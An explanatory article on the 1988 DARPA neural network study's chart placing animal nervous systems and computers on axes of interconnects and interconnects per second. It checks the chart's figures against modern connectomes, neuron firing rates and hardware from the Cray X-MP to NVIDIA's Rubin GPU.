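# The 1988 DARPA chart comparing animal nervous systems with computers

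## What does the chart show, and why was it drawn?

In 1987 and 1988, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, sponsored a review of neural network research, run by Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A neural network is a computing system loosely modelled on nervous tissue. Many simple units pass numbers to one another over weighted connections, and the network learns by adjusting the weights. The final report, *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989), contains a small chart that compares animals by how many connections their nervous systems have and how many of those connections they can use each second. Companion charts put the computers of the day on the same two scales, so that readers could ask which animal, if any, a computer of 1988 could match.

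The animal chart is titled "Computational Capabilities of Biological Networks". It plots storage on the horizontal axis and speed on the vertical one. Both scales are logarithmic, and each label on the speed axis, from 10³ to 10¹², is a thousand times the one before. Six animals are plotted as points: a worm, a leech, a fly, a cockroach, a bee and *Aplysia*, a sea slug that neurobiologists often study because its nerve cells are large. The seventh entry, man, is off the scale at 10¹⁴ connections and 10¹⁶ connection uses per second, so the chart gives those numbers in a label. They rest on rounded counts of brain cells and an assumed rate of 100 cycles a second. Of the six plotted animals, only the fly has a number in the text of the report's overview, a speed of 10⁹.

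### The units

In 1988, engineers normally rated a computer by its words of memory and by how many instructions or floating-point operations (sums and products on numbers with a fractional part) it could carry out per second. MIT Lincoln Laboratory instead chose two measures that neural network researchers already used. It measured storage in interconnects and speed in interconnects processed per second. An interconnect is a weighted connection between two units of a network. Its biological counterpart is the synapse, the contact through which one nerve cell influences another.

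The reason for the change lies in the arithmetic that a unit performs. A unit with n inputs multiplies each incoming signal x by the weight w of its connection and adds up the products:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

In the simplest design, the unit then outputs +1 if the sum s reaches a threshold and −1 if it does not. Computing each term and adding it to s takes one multiplication and one addition, a pair of steps engineers call a multiply-accumulate. The study counted one multiply-accumulate per interconnect. The unit compares s with the threshold only once, however many inputs it has. A typical network has far more interconnects than units, so counting interconnects captures nearly all of the computation. It also captures nearly all of the memory, because the machine has to store a weight for each interconnect.

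The report gives an example with two layers of units, each a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 units, in which every unit in one layer links to every unit in the other. This network has only 8,192 units but 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 interconnects, which the report rounds to 16 million. (The report describes every element as linked to every other. Taken literally, that would include links within a layer and give about 33.5 million pairs, so the 16 million counts only links between the layers.) Doubling the side of each grid to 128 would multiply the number of units by four and the number of interconnects by sixteen, to about 268 million.

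One pass of signals through the smaller network takes about 16.8 million multiply-accumulates. Lincoln Laboratory used the word "simulator" for any computer that runs a neural network in software, and it estimated that the simulators of the day handled roughly 10⁷ interconnects per second. One pass would take about 1.7 seconds at that speed and 17 milliseconds at the speed the laboratory gave for a fly.

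Dividing speed by storage gives the update rate, the number of times per second a system can use each of its connections. For humans it is 10¹⁶ / 10¹⁴ = 100. The chart needs two axes because a machine can have plenty of storage and little speed, or the reverse. Some of the small computers that the study examined had enough storage for a large network but took a very long time to run it.

The measure of storage applies only to simulated networks. In a chip built as a neural network, resistors hold the weights, and Lincoln Laboratory noted that storage would then need another definition. Placing a bee and a computer on the same axes also assumes that a synapse does about as much as one multiplication and one addition, and this assumption matters more for the animals. Lincoln Laboratory introduced its artificial neurons under the heading "The Modest Analogy", and the whole comparison depends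 on that analogy.

### The companion charts

The animal chart includes no computers. Four more charts in the study use the same two axes, and readers are told at the start that these axes will recur.

| Title of the chart | What it plots |
|---|---|
| Computational Capabilities of Biological Networks | Six animals, with man off the scale |
| Computational Capabilities of Neural Network Simulators | Computers of the day, in two groups, below and above a price of $100,000 |
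| Computational Requirements for Current Applications | The needs of the neural network applications that the study reviewed |
| Projected Computational Capabilities for Advanced Simulators | The directions in which new chips and memories would extend the simulators |
| Implementation Technologies and Potential Applications | Experimental neural network chips, singly and in groups, and an optical system |

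The simulator chart comes close to showing animals and computers together, since it labels the region that the animals occupy "Biological networks". The applications chart has the same label. Neither chart names individual species, so the technical report's overview has no picture with a labelled bee beside a labelled supercomputer. If such a picture exists, it comes from the separate Executive Summary, from the trade edition (AFCEA International Press' *DARPA Neural Network Study*, 1988, reprinted in 1990), or from someone who later laid one chart over the other.

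Writers date the work to either 1988 or 1989 because it appeared in several editions. The study ran from 8 October 1987 to 26 February 1988. The foreword is dated June 1988, and the overview describes a July 1988 conference as upcoming. Lincoln Laboratory issued the whole study as a technical report on 22 March 1989. The charts therefore describe the computers and expectations of early 1988, even in editions dated 1989.

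### The study behind the charts

Neural networks had been in and out of favour before. Research began in the 1940s, and in the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a network that learned to recognise simple patterns. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT then pointed out that a single-layer perceptron could not compute the "exclusive or", a function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. DARPA largely abandoned the subject for artificial intelligence based on symbols and rules. Funding stayed scarce for about fifteen years, until the 1980s, when new models and a practical way to train networks of more than one layer brought researchers back (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020, *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*).

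By the summer of 1987, neural networks had become fashionable again. About 2,000 people came to a conference in San Diego, start-ups were attracting venture capital, and a call for position papers from Jasper Lupo of DARPA's Tactical Technology Office drew almost 300 replies. Alfred Gschwendtner of Lincoln Laboratory suggested that DARPA sponsor a national study first, and Lupo agreed. Gschwendtner managed the study, and Bernard Widrow, a Stanford professor, directed it. Five panels covered theory, the state of the technology, simulation, applications and new hardware, and a sixth drew up a programme plan. They heard about 250 presentations in under five months. Garfinkel (1988), in *Computers you can train work somewhat like a brain*, put the study's cost at $700,000.

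The panels had to find out how much of the excitement about neural networks was deserved. Widrow wrote in his overview that hype "casts a dark shadow" over the field and made it hard for DARPA to get involved. The physicist Richard Feynman, who spoke to the panels shortly before his death, gave them three questions that members repeated throughout: what good are neural networks, how do you know that, and what other techniques would do the same job and how well?

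Most of the people answering were insiders. Widrow had developed one of the earliest learning networks with Marcian Hoff in 1959. Lincoln Laboratory said the speakers and guests at the opening symposium included many of the field's leading proponents, and many of them later served on the panels or the steering committee. Minsky did give a workshop talk titled "Progress in Neural Networks?", and the finished report describes weak results plainly. But researchers who stood to gain from a large programme helped produce both the charts and the advice.

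### From the charts to a budget

The charts, taken in order, are an argument for spending money on hardware. A fly works at 10⁹ interconnects per second and the simulators at about 10⁷, a hundredfold less. Existing applications fill only a small dark patch in the lower left corner. Within five or six years, faster chips and larger memories would extend the technology's range to about 10¹⁰ interconnects of storage and 10¹² interconnects per second. MIT Lincoln Laboratory concluded that hardware was limiting the development of important applications, and warned that without better machines the field would "drift off into the wilderness" again.

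The applications chart fits this conclusion badly. The applications sit well within the limits of what simulators could do, but they would probably be close to those limits if hardware were the constraint. Of the 77 applications reported to the study, four had reached practical use. Perhaps the most commercially successful was a single-neuron device for steadying the signal on long-distance telephone lines.

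Lincoln Laboratory replied that researchers without funding had worked on cheap personal computers and chosen problems to suit them, so even modest funding would soon lead them to use up the spare capacity. One network, which filled in the outline of a tank half hidden by trees in laser radar images, already had 17 million interconnects and ran slowly on a VAX minicomputer. The argument is plausible, but a chart of what researchers had attempted cannot show what they would have attempted with better machines.

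The chart's axes leave out other constraints. The mathematical theory of training covered only networks with modest numbers of units, and the study acknowledged that too little was known about how training time would grow on large, real problems. In hindsight, the emphasis on hardware looks partly right. Alspector, who had sat on the study's hardware panel, and Dietterich attribute the long failure to train networks of many layers largely to a lack of computing power, but they also credit much larger datasets and better algorithms for the eventual success.

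DARPA projected that in five years the electronic neurons of a network could approach the complexity of a bee's nervous system, according to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, which reprints an article from February 1989. "Bees are pretty smart compared with smart weapons," said Craig Fields, the agency's deputy director for research. *Military Funding*, a later essay on a Swarthmore College website, says instead that DARPA hoped for a system with the *intelligence* of a bee. The charts don't support that version, because they compare connections and speed. A computer that matched a bee on both would still need a network trained to navigate or find flowers.

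Pennisi, in *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*, reported that the panels recommended spending more than $400 million over eight years. Popular Science ranked the proposed programme among the largest DARPA would ever have undertaken. *Military Funding* gives $390 million over the same period, which is close enough that it could be the same proposal before rounding.

DARPA committed much less than the $50 million a year that the panels' figure implies. In November 1988 it announced $33 million over 17 months, or about $23 million a year. A Pentagon spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times (*The Nation*, 1988) that officials would then look at the results before deciding whether to spend more. The money went first to testing whether neural networks were worth having at all, which addressed Feynman's third question. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* listed sonar signals,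 continuous speech and automatic target recognition as the first applications, along with comparisons of neural networks against Bayesian classifiers, an established statistical method, for speed, accuracy and cost.

The trial went well enough for DARPA to follow it with a full-scale programme, and the two together lasted eight years. By Alspector and Dietterich's account, neural networks were clearly superior in evaluations on speech, target recognition and sonar. But ordinary digital processors improved so fast that they overtook the special-purpose chips from the same period.

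## Where do the animal figures come from, and do they hold up?

Only the human figures on the animal chart come with a calculation. MIT Lincoln Laboratory started with 100 billion neurons, or nerve cells, gave each one 1,000 connections, and assumed that the system runs at about 100 cycles a second:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections each = 10¹⁴ interconnects

10¹⁴ interconnects × 100 uses per second = 10¹⁶ interconnects per second

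The multiplication is right, but the passage around it has several errors. It describes 10¹⁶ as "10,000 billion", which is 10¹³, instead of "ten million billion". The chart also gives 10¹⁶, so the mistake is probably just in the wording.

The passage also confuses the whole brain with the cerebral cortex, its folded outer layer. Lincoln Laboratory described a cortex that has 100 billion neurons, weighs about three pounds, covers 0.15 square metres and is two millimetres thick. A sheet of that size has a volume of 300 cubic centimetres and, since brain tissue is about as dense as water, would weigh around 300 grams, or two-thirds of a pound. The stated weight and neuron count fit a whole brain, though the area and thickness fit a cortex. By modern counts, the brain has about 86 billion neurons, only about 16 billion of them in the cortex. The same report's neurobiology chapter is closer to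 the modern cortical count, giving "tens of billions" of neurons for a large cortical sheet.

The passage also mistakenly gives each neuron 1,000 dendrites. Dendrites are the branches on which a neuron receives signals, and a neuron has far fewer than 1,000 main branches. Each branch carries many synapses, so the figure makes sense only as a number of synapses.

The total of 10¹⁴ synapses still holds up fairly well. If the cortex alone had that many, its 16 billion neurons would average about 6,250 each, which is within the neurobiology chapter's range of 1,000 to 100,000. Most of the brain's other neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with only a handful of inputs each, so they add much less to the total than their numbers suggest. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2017) gave similar totals of about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) synapses in women and 150 trillion in men, though in a blog post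 and not in a study of his own.

The agreement is partly luck, because Lincoln Laboratory could choose from a wide range of figures. Its neurobiology chapter gives the brain 10 to 1,000 billion neurons, with 1,000 to 100,000 synapses each, so the total could be anywhere from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The overview used a neuron count from the middle of its range and the lowest synapse count. The simulation panel gave a figure of up to 10⁴ connections per neuron in biological tissue, which would have made the human total 10¹⁵.

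### The other animals

The overview gives no derivation for the fly's speed of 10⁹ or any other plotted point. The neurobiology chapter would be the most natural place for a source, but it has none. Lincoln Laboratory discussed bats, barn owls, cats and macaques there, but gave no neuron or synapse count for any of the six plotted animals.

It is also unclear which species the "worm" and "fly" points stand for, and a housefly is much bigger than a fruit fly. The worm is most likely *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. According to Emmons (2015), in *The beginning of connectomics*, it in 1986 became the first animal with a complete published set of synaptic connections. The study could therefore have based its worm figure on a real count. It had no such map for the other animals, and Emmons notes that 26 years passed before better computers and other advances made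 new studies of this kind possible.

Researchers now call such a map of neurons and their synapses a connectome. The worm's has since become more complete. Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, analysed whole-animal maps of both sexes that include gap junctions (direct electrical contacts between cells) as well as chemical synapses.

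The brain of the fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, has also been mapped. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) reconstructed an adult female's brain from electron microscope images and found 139,255 neurons with 54.5 million synapses between them.

Evidence on the larger insects is much thinner. Lemire gave the honeybee just under a million neurons and about a billion synapses. The LessWrong post *gpt 175bee*, which measures language models in "beepower", equates a cockroach with a model of about 1.3 bees. That implies about 1.3 billion connections, but the post is too light-hearted to check the chart against.

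| Label on the chart | Animal counted | Neurons | Synapses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | *C. elegans* | about 300 | about 10,000 | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Leech | Medicinal leech | about 10,000 | – | Textbook figure |
| *Aplysia* | Sea slug | about 20,000 | – | Textbook figure |
| Fly | Fruit fly (female, brain only) | 139,255 | 54.5 million | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Cockroach | Cockroach | about 1 million | about 1.3 billion | Textbook figure for neurons; *gpt 175bee* for synapses |
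| Bee | Honeybee | just under 1 million | about 1 billion | Lemire |
| Man | Human (brain only) | about 86 billion | 100 to 150 trillion | Textbook figure for neurons; Lemire for synapses |

The textbook figures are round numbers, but the table still shows why neuron counts are a poor guide to an animal's position on the chart's storage axis. The fruit fly has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm but more than 5,000 times as many synapses.

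### Checking the fly

The fly is the only plotted animal with both a stated speed and a modern connectome. Dividing its speed by its number of synapses gives the update rate that the chart would imply:

10⁹ / 54.5 million ≈ 18 uses per synapse per second

This number is believable, but it depends heavily on which synapses are counted. The 54.5 million includes only synapses between neurons that Dorkenwald and colleagues had reconstructed. Their software detected about 130 million in the whole brain, which would lower the rate to about 8.

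Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, mapped the brain and nerve cord (the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord) of a male fruit fly and found 166,691 neurons. Their software detected 46 million sites that send signals and 312 million that receive them. One sending site in a fly usually contacts several receivers, so the number of synapses depends on which kind of site one counts. About a fifth of the synapses the software reports are false, and it misses about a fifth of the real ones. These errors nearly cancel in the total, but they matter for anyone tracing a particular circuit.

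One could also count connected pairs of neurons. Two units in an artificial network normally share one connection with one weight, but two fly neurons can share many synapses, so all the synapses from one neuron to another might count as a single interconnect with a large weight. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* gives 2,701,601 such connections for a female fly's brain, leaving out the weakest ones.

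| What counts as one interconnect | Number | Uses per second implied by a speed of 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Connected pair, weakest left out (female brain) | 2.7 million | 370 |
| Connected pair (male brain and nerve cord) | 25.6 million | 39 |
| Synapse between reconstructed neurons (female brain) | 54.5 million | 18 |
| Any detected synapse (female brain) | about 130 million | 8 |
| Any receiving site (male brain and nerve cord) | 312 million | 3 |

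An interconnect on the chart stands for a synapse, so 18 or 8 is the fairest reading, though a connected pair is arguably closer to what a network simulator stores.

The study may have given the fly the same 100 cycles a second as the human. In that case it must have assumed 10 million interconnects, about a fifth of the modern count of 54.5 million. Using the modern count would raise the fly's speed to 5.45 × 10⁹ interconnects a second, which would move the point up the chart's logarithmic axis by only a quarter of the distance between two labels. The chart's 10⁹ was a good guess for a figure with no stated source, published decades before anyone had mapped a fly's brain.

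### How often do neurons fire?

The assumption of 100 cycles a second matters much more for the human figure. A neuron sends a signal by firing a brief electrical pulse, or spike, which travels along its output fibre to all of its synapses. If a use of an interconnect means the arrival of a spike at a synapse, then speed is the number of synapses multiplied by the average firing rate. With 10¹⁴ synapses, the results are:

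| Average spikes per neuron per second | Interconnects per second |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10¹³ |
| 1 | 10¹⁴ |
| 100 | 10¹⁶ |

(By coincidence, the lowest rate gives exactly the "10,000 billion" that the overview printed by mistake.)

Lincoln Laboratory did not explain why it chose 100 spikes a second. Neurons can certainly fire that fast, and the neurobiology chapter gives rates of up to several hundred. But those are peak rates, and the calculation needs an average over all neurons, including those silent at the time. When the report's simulation panel worked out how much data an experiment on 1,000 active recording sites would produce, it allowed for up to 50 spikes a second at each site. An average of 100 for the entire brain is hard to reconcile with a maximum of 50 at sites chosen for being active.

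Energy is another reason to doubt it, since every spike uses energy and the human brain runs on only about 20 watts. Estimates based on the energy available to the cortex usually give an average firing rate between 0.1 and a few spikes a second per neuron. At one spike a second, the human speed would be 10¹⁴, a hundredth of the chart's figure.

This would also change the ratios between the animals' speeds. On the chart, a human is ten million times as fast as a fly. If human neurons average one spike a second and the fly's speed stays at 10⁹, the ratio drops to 100,000. Calculating the true ratio requires the average firing rate in each species, and using a single rate for all animals would hide any difference between those rates.

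A better defence of the 100 is that it may not have been meant as a firing rate. The overview says only that the system "operates at about 100 Hz". According to the neurobiology chapter, neurons have computing times of tens of milliseconds, because a receiving cell typically has to average many spikes to register a firing rate. At 100 Hz a cycle lasts 10 milliseconds, which is a little shorter but of the same order. An ordinary simulator also works in cycles, and on each one it multiplies every input by its weight, even if the input is zero. It therefore does as much work for a silent neuron as for a busy one. A machine that simulated 10¹⁴ connections this way, 100 times a second, really would need 10¹⁶ multiply-accumulates a second.

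So 10¹⁶ is a reasonable estimate of the computation needed to run a brain-sized network on a machine that updates everything at every step. It is probably about 100 times too high as a count of the signals that reach synapses in a brain. The neurobiology chapter itself warned against thinking of neurons as clocked devices, because the brain doesn't show the tight synchronisation a clock would require.

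### Is one multiply-accumulate a fair price?

Even if the count of synaptic events were exact, one multiply-accumulate per event could be the wrong conversion. Lincoln Laboratory published a good deal of evidence that one is too few.

The neurobiology chapter called the simple sum-and-threshold model reasonably accurate for many neurons, but said newer methods had revealed much more complicated mechanisms. Inputs that arrive on the same dendrite can affect one another before they reach the cell body, so their combined effect can differ from their sum. According to the chapter, many neuroscientists had come to think of a neuron as more like a microprocessor. The chapter's panel wanted researchers to try artificial units that could multiply inputs together or change their behaviour over time.

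The wiring is also more varied than in the model. Some synapses connect to other synapses, some carry signals in both directions, and some are electrical. Researchers had identified about 50 neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals across a synapse. A single weight can represent how strongly one cell excites or inhibits another at a given moment, but not a chemical that changes how a whole group of cells responds for the next few minutes.

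Simulating the timing of spikes also adds to the computation required. A spike lasts about a millisecond, and the delay before it arrives can affect what the receiving cell does. A simulator that preserves this timing might have to take a step every millisecond. If it processed all 10¹⁴ human connections at every step, it would need 10¹⁷ multiply-accumulates a second, ten times the chart's figure. It could avoid most of that work by processing only the connections that carry a spike, but it would then have to track every spike in transit.

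Models that describe neurons with differential equations, which specify how a quantity changes over time, can also need more memory. The simulation panel noted that one widely used method of solving these equations may store up to 14 values for each variable.

The chart also leaves out learning, since it counts only the computation needed to run a network with fixed weights. The simulation panel pointed out that changing the weights takes much more computation per step, and that training a network could take over a hundred times as long as running it. Animals learn while they act, so some of their synaptic events presumably adjust the synapse as well as transmit a signal.

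The simulation panel distinguished simulations of biological networks from work with simplified units. It wrote that the biological simulations "seem to be more computationally difficult" because real neurons contain several different physical processes. The speeds on the companion charts come from machines running simplified units. A computer that matched the fly's 10⁹ with such units could still be far too slow to simulate a fly's nervous system in detail.

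But there are also reasons to think the figure is too high. Synapses are noisy and often release no transmitter when a spike arrives. The neurobiology chapter said nobody knew how many of a cell's thousands of synapses were strong, or even working, at a given time. It cited estimates that anywhere from a few to hundreds of active synapses can make a cell fire. In a network where each neuron has 1,000 inputs and all fire at the same average rate, a neuron receives 1,000 spikes for every one it sends. These aren't all wasted, since some are inhibitory and others arrive too far apart to add up, but many could probably be lost without changing the output.

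Redundancy would lower the estimate of the computation needed further. If a brain uses many unreliable cells to produce one reliable signal, an engineer with reliable parts might need only a few units for the same job. The neurobiology chapter described the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's proposal that the brain's basic processing elements are groups of neurons, not single cells. If that is right, counting every synapse could greatly overstate the useful computation. But the chapter called such organising principles "very controversial" and gave no figure for the possible reduction.

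These arguments partly concern different goals. Reproducing the electrical activity of a bee's brain requires simulating dendrites, timing and chemistry, and one multiply-accumulate per event is almost certainly too little computation for that. A machine that only has to find flowers as well as a bee does might need much less, because its designers can leave out whatever the task doesn't require. DARPA wanted useful machines, so its aim was closer to the second goal, but we can't tell from a count of synapses how much of a bee's brain an engineer could leave out.

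## How far behind were the computers, and where do later machines fall?

The fastest simulator on Lincoln Laboratory's list, the MX-1/16, was still experimental. The laboratory was building it from sixteen signal-processing chips and had only projected figures for it. Its projected speed was about an eighth of the speed the study assigned to a fly. The machines researchers could already use were even slower.

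| Machine | Price | Storage (interconnects) | Speed (interconnects per second) | Times slower than the fly's 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM PC/AT | $5,000 | 100,000 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Sun 3 workstation | $20,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 4,000 |
| Connection Machine CM-2 | $2 million | 64 million | 13 million | 77 |
| Cray X-MP | $4 million | 2 million | 50 million | 20 |
| MX-1/16 (projected) | $300,000 | 50 million | 120 million | 8 |

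None of the computers came near the human point on the chart. The Cray had a 50-millionth of the human brain's storage and a 200-millionth of its speed. Even with enough storage for the weights, it would have needed more than six years to perform the 10¹⁶ connection uses that the study assigned to one second of human brain activity.

The computers were much closer to the fly. The CM-2 could hold 64 million interconnects, more than the 54.5 million synapses in the modern count for a fruit fly's brain, but it would have taken about five seconds to use each interconnect once. A VAX minicomputer, which could hold 32 million interconnects and process 100,000 a second, would have taken more than five minutes to use each of its own once.

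### Why a Cray did little better than a plug-in board

Texas Instruments' Odyssey, a $15,000 board that plugged into another computer, reached 20 million interconnects per second. The $4 million Cray reached 50 million, so the Odyssey delivered about 100 times as much speed per dollar.

Most of the work was multiply-accumulates, and the study's simulation panel pointed out that the weights sit in memory in a predictable order. Engineers already had cheap chips for this kind of work, called digital signal processors, which they used for tasks such as filtering. The price of a Cray included 64-bit arithmetic, although the Odyssey needed only 16 bits. It also included very fast general-purpose logic, which was probably unnecessary for a long sum of products.

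Using thousands of processors didn't help much either. The CM-2 had 65,536 of them, so at 13 million interconnects per second, each handled only about 200. The units of a neural network constantly pass signals to one another, and on the Connection Machine, sending these messages between processors delayed the arithmetic. The panel thought it was a fallacy that thousands of slow processors must be the best way to imitate thousands of slow neurons, because connections are much harder to provide in a computer than in a brain.

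Some of the shortfall was due to immature software. Witbrock and Zagha (1989), in *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer*, cited 40 million connections per second for a later program on the CM-2 and estimated that another ran at 400 to 650 million. The faster program brought the CM-2, which had looked 77 times slower than a fly, to within a factor of about two of the fly's speed.

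### How firm were the speeds?

The study gives conflicting figures for several machines. Its overview lists the PC/AT's speed as 25,000 interconnects per second, but one of the simulation panel's tables lists it as 160,000. The VAX is listed at either 100,000 or 2 million, and the Odyssey at either 20 million or 5 million. The VAX's storage also differs, at 32 million interconnects in the overview and 100,000 in a panel table.

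The panel said that differences of orders of magnitude were probably significant but that readers should treat small ones with great caution. By that standard, the PC/AT was far slower than the fly's 10⁹, but the Cray's lead over the Odyssey means little.

Part of the trouble was that the unit had no standard definition, as Witbrock and Zagha complained. Some speeds included the time a machine spends fetching weights and inputs from memory, while others may have counted only the arithmetic. Speeds could also leave out the function that turns an artificial neuron's sum into its output. Witbrock and Zagha measured training, so for them processing one connection meant a forward pass to compute the output and a backward pass to work out how to change the weight. That takes two or three multiply-accumulates, where the study counted one.

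They also listed 13 million connections per second for a 65,536-processor Connection Machine, separately from the CM-2. Lincoln Laboratory gave the same number for the CM-2, so the laboratory may have used the older model's training speed.

Leaving out the time needed to fetch data can greatly overstate a computer's speed. The simulation panel described a proposed chip with 1,024 multipliers, each working 10 million times a second, for a total of about 10 billion interconnects per second. But the chip could store only about 20,000 weights. If it had to read weights from outside memory, its speed would fall by a factor of 25, to 400 million interconnects per second.

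### The forecasts and what engineers built

The overview forecast 10¹⁰ interconnects and 10¹² interconnects per second by about 1994. This forecast relied on experimental approaches such as analog chips and optical systems, and the overview predicted that single chips would approach 10¹² interconnects per second on their own. The simulation panel, in the same report, was much more cautious. It expected gradual growth for three years and about a tenfold improvement in standard signal processors and memory chips by the end of the century.

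The cautious forecast was the first to be overtaken. In 1989, Witbrock and Zagha trained a network at 901 million connections per second on the GF11, an experimental IBM supercomputer which then had only 356 of its 566 processors fully working. By their count, each connection took 4.23 floating-point operations, so the machine did about 1.9 billion multiply-accumulates (two operations each) a second. That was nearly twice the study's figure for a fly's nervous system, in the same unit, less than two years after the panels finished.

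The network on the GF11 had only 13,826 connections, not many more than a worm's 10,000 or so synapses. Each processor ran its own copy of the network on different training examples, and the program could handle at most about 175,000 weights. So the GF11 computed as fast as a fly's nervous system but had less storage than a Sun workstation. Its speed depended on changing the weights only once per pass through all the examples. The authors estimated that much more frequent changes would cut the speed to about 180 million, even with 512 processors.

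Two years later, one chip could do as much. Hammerstrom and Tahara (1991), in *CNAPS (Connected Network of Adaptive ProcessorS)*, put the speed of their company's new chip at 1.6 billion connections per second with 8-bit weights, using about 4 watts. With 16-bit weights and inputs it ran at 0.8 billion, over 100 times the speed projected for each signal processor in the MX-1/16.

The optimistic forecast still looks far too high. A CNAPS chip held 256K (about 262,000) 8-bit weights. It would have taken 625 chips to reach 10¹² connections per second and about 38,000 to hold 10¹⁰ weights. Even with one-bit weights and inputs, a chip reached 12.8 billion connections per second, about an eightieth of 10¹². Other designs may have come closer by giving up precision or flexibility.

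By the mid-1990s there was a market for neural network hardware. *Survey of neural network hardware* (Lindsey and Lindblad, 1995) covered digital, analog and hybrid chips, accelerator cards and multi-board machines, most of them commercial. A 1996 survey, *Special-Purpose Digital Hardware for Neural Networks*, found one trend towards simple, fast structures and another towards more general designs. The more general designs eventually became dominant.

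Lincoln Laboratory also polled about 40 experts on the next 25 years. One question was whether the processing capabilities of neural networks would equal or exceed those of the human brain by then. The applications panel reported that the experts didn't expect this except for specialised functions, and gave a figure of 66%. The poll was informal, and the panel counted every answer from people who gave more than one. (Another question asked whether very advanced networks would show psychokinesis. The panel reported that the experts thought this very unlikely, with a figure of 85%.)

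The 25 years ended in 2013, and the majority was right. Neural networks had become good at specialised tasks such as labelling photographs, but they were far from equivalent to a human mind. Matching the chart's numbers was clearly not enough to match a brain, because a computer had by then passed the human point on the chart. China's Tianhe-2, the fastest supercomputer of 2013, ran at about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on a standard test, or 1.7 × 10¹⁶ multiply-accumulates a second. It had at least a petabyte of memory, enough for more than 2 × 10¹⁴ four-byte weights.

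### A current chip on the same axes

Rubin is a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that now does most neural network arithmetic. NVIDIA, its maker, lists 288 gigabytes of memory, which the chip can read at 19.2 terabytes a second. With 4-bit numbers its peak is 35 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and with 8-bit numbers it is half that. (NVIDIA also advertises 50 × 10¹⁵ for 4-bit numbers, but that figure assumes that the chip can skip some of the weights.)

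There are two ways to turn these figures into interconnects per second:

speed from arithmetic = FLOP/s ÷ 2

speed from memory = bytes read per second ÷ bytes per weight

With 4-bit weights, which take half a byte each, the first gives 1.75 × 10¹⁶ and the second 3.84 × 10¹³. The table leaves out the small scaling factors that 4-bit formats also store.

| One Rubin GPU | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
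|---|---|---|
| Storage | 5.8 × 10¹¹ | 2.9 × 10¹¹ |
| Speed from arithmetic | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ | 8.75 × 10¹⁵ |
| Speed from memory | 3.8 × 10¹³ | 1.9 × 10¹³ |
| Chips needed for 10¹⁴ interconnects | 174 | 348 |
| Chips needed for 10¹⁶ per second, by arithmetic | 1 | 2 |
| Chips needed for 10¹⁶ per second, by memory | 261 | 521 |

The two speeds differ by a factor of about 456, so the chip has to use each weight about 456 times per read from memory to keep its arithmetic units busy. Operators do this by running many inputs through the network together, using each weight for all of them after reading it once. Witbrock and Zagha did the same on the GF11, whose main memory was so slow that the processors would have been idle at least half the time. They moved a batch of weights into faster memory and used it for several training examples before fetching the next batch.

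A brain has only one stream of experience to process, so the speed from memory is the fairer measure for a single brain-sized network that has to respond to each moment as it comes. By that measure, the human point needs 261 chips. NVIDIA sells Rubin in racks of 72, so four racks would cover both axes. With the memory speed of 22 terabytes a second that Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported in January 2026, the count would fall to 228.

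Rubin's ratio of speed to storage is surprisingly close to the chart's ratio for a human. Rubin can read its whole memory about 67 times a second, and the study assumed that a person uses each connection 100 times a second. If the true human speed is nearer 10¹⁴, as average firing rates suggest, three chips would be fast enough, but 174 would still be needed to hold the weights.

Even 174 Rubin chips are too few for a network wired like a brain. In a dense artificial network, a weight's place in memory shows which two units it connects. A brain has only a tiny fraction of the possible connections, so a computer also has to store where each one goes. Bailey and Hammerstrom (1986) noted in *How to Make a Billion Connections* that the tables of weights and addresses take up most of the chip area in such a machine. Identifying one of 10¹¹ neurons takes 37 bits, about nine times as many as a 4-bit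 weight. Storing a weight and an address for each of 10¹⁴ connections would fill about 1,800 Rubin chips, though a more compact format could reduce that number. The calculation also leaves out the time chips spend exchanging signals, which is what slowed the Connection Machine.

### What passing the fly's point brought

One Rubin GPU could store the weights of about 10,000 fruit fly brains. But simulating a fly had to wait for a map of which neurons connect to which, not for more computing power. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), teams in 2019 and 2022 built models from about 15% of the fly's neurons and guessed many of the connections from the cells' shapes and positions. These models could predict little about what particular neurons would do.

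That changed with the complete wiring diagram by Dorkenwald and colleagues, which Philip Shiu and colleagues used in 2024 to build a model of the whole fly brain. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model works. Incoming spikes raise or lower each model neuron's voltage, which otherwise drifts back to its resting level. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires, resets and stays silent for 2.2 milliseconds. Every spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to arrive, and the connection weights never change.

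In one test, the modellers stimulated about 20 neurons that detect sugar, and activity spread to only a few hundred others. Experiments on real flies have confirmed the model's predictions about feeding. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) calls the model a genuine whole-brain model with "highly simplified neuronal dynamics". It has no learning, hormones or internal states such as hunger, and it treats each neuron as a single point without branches.

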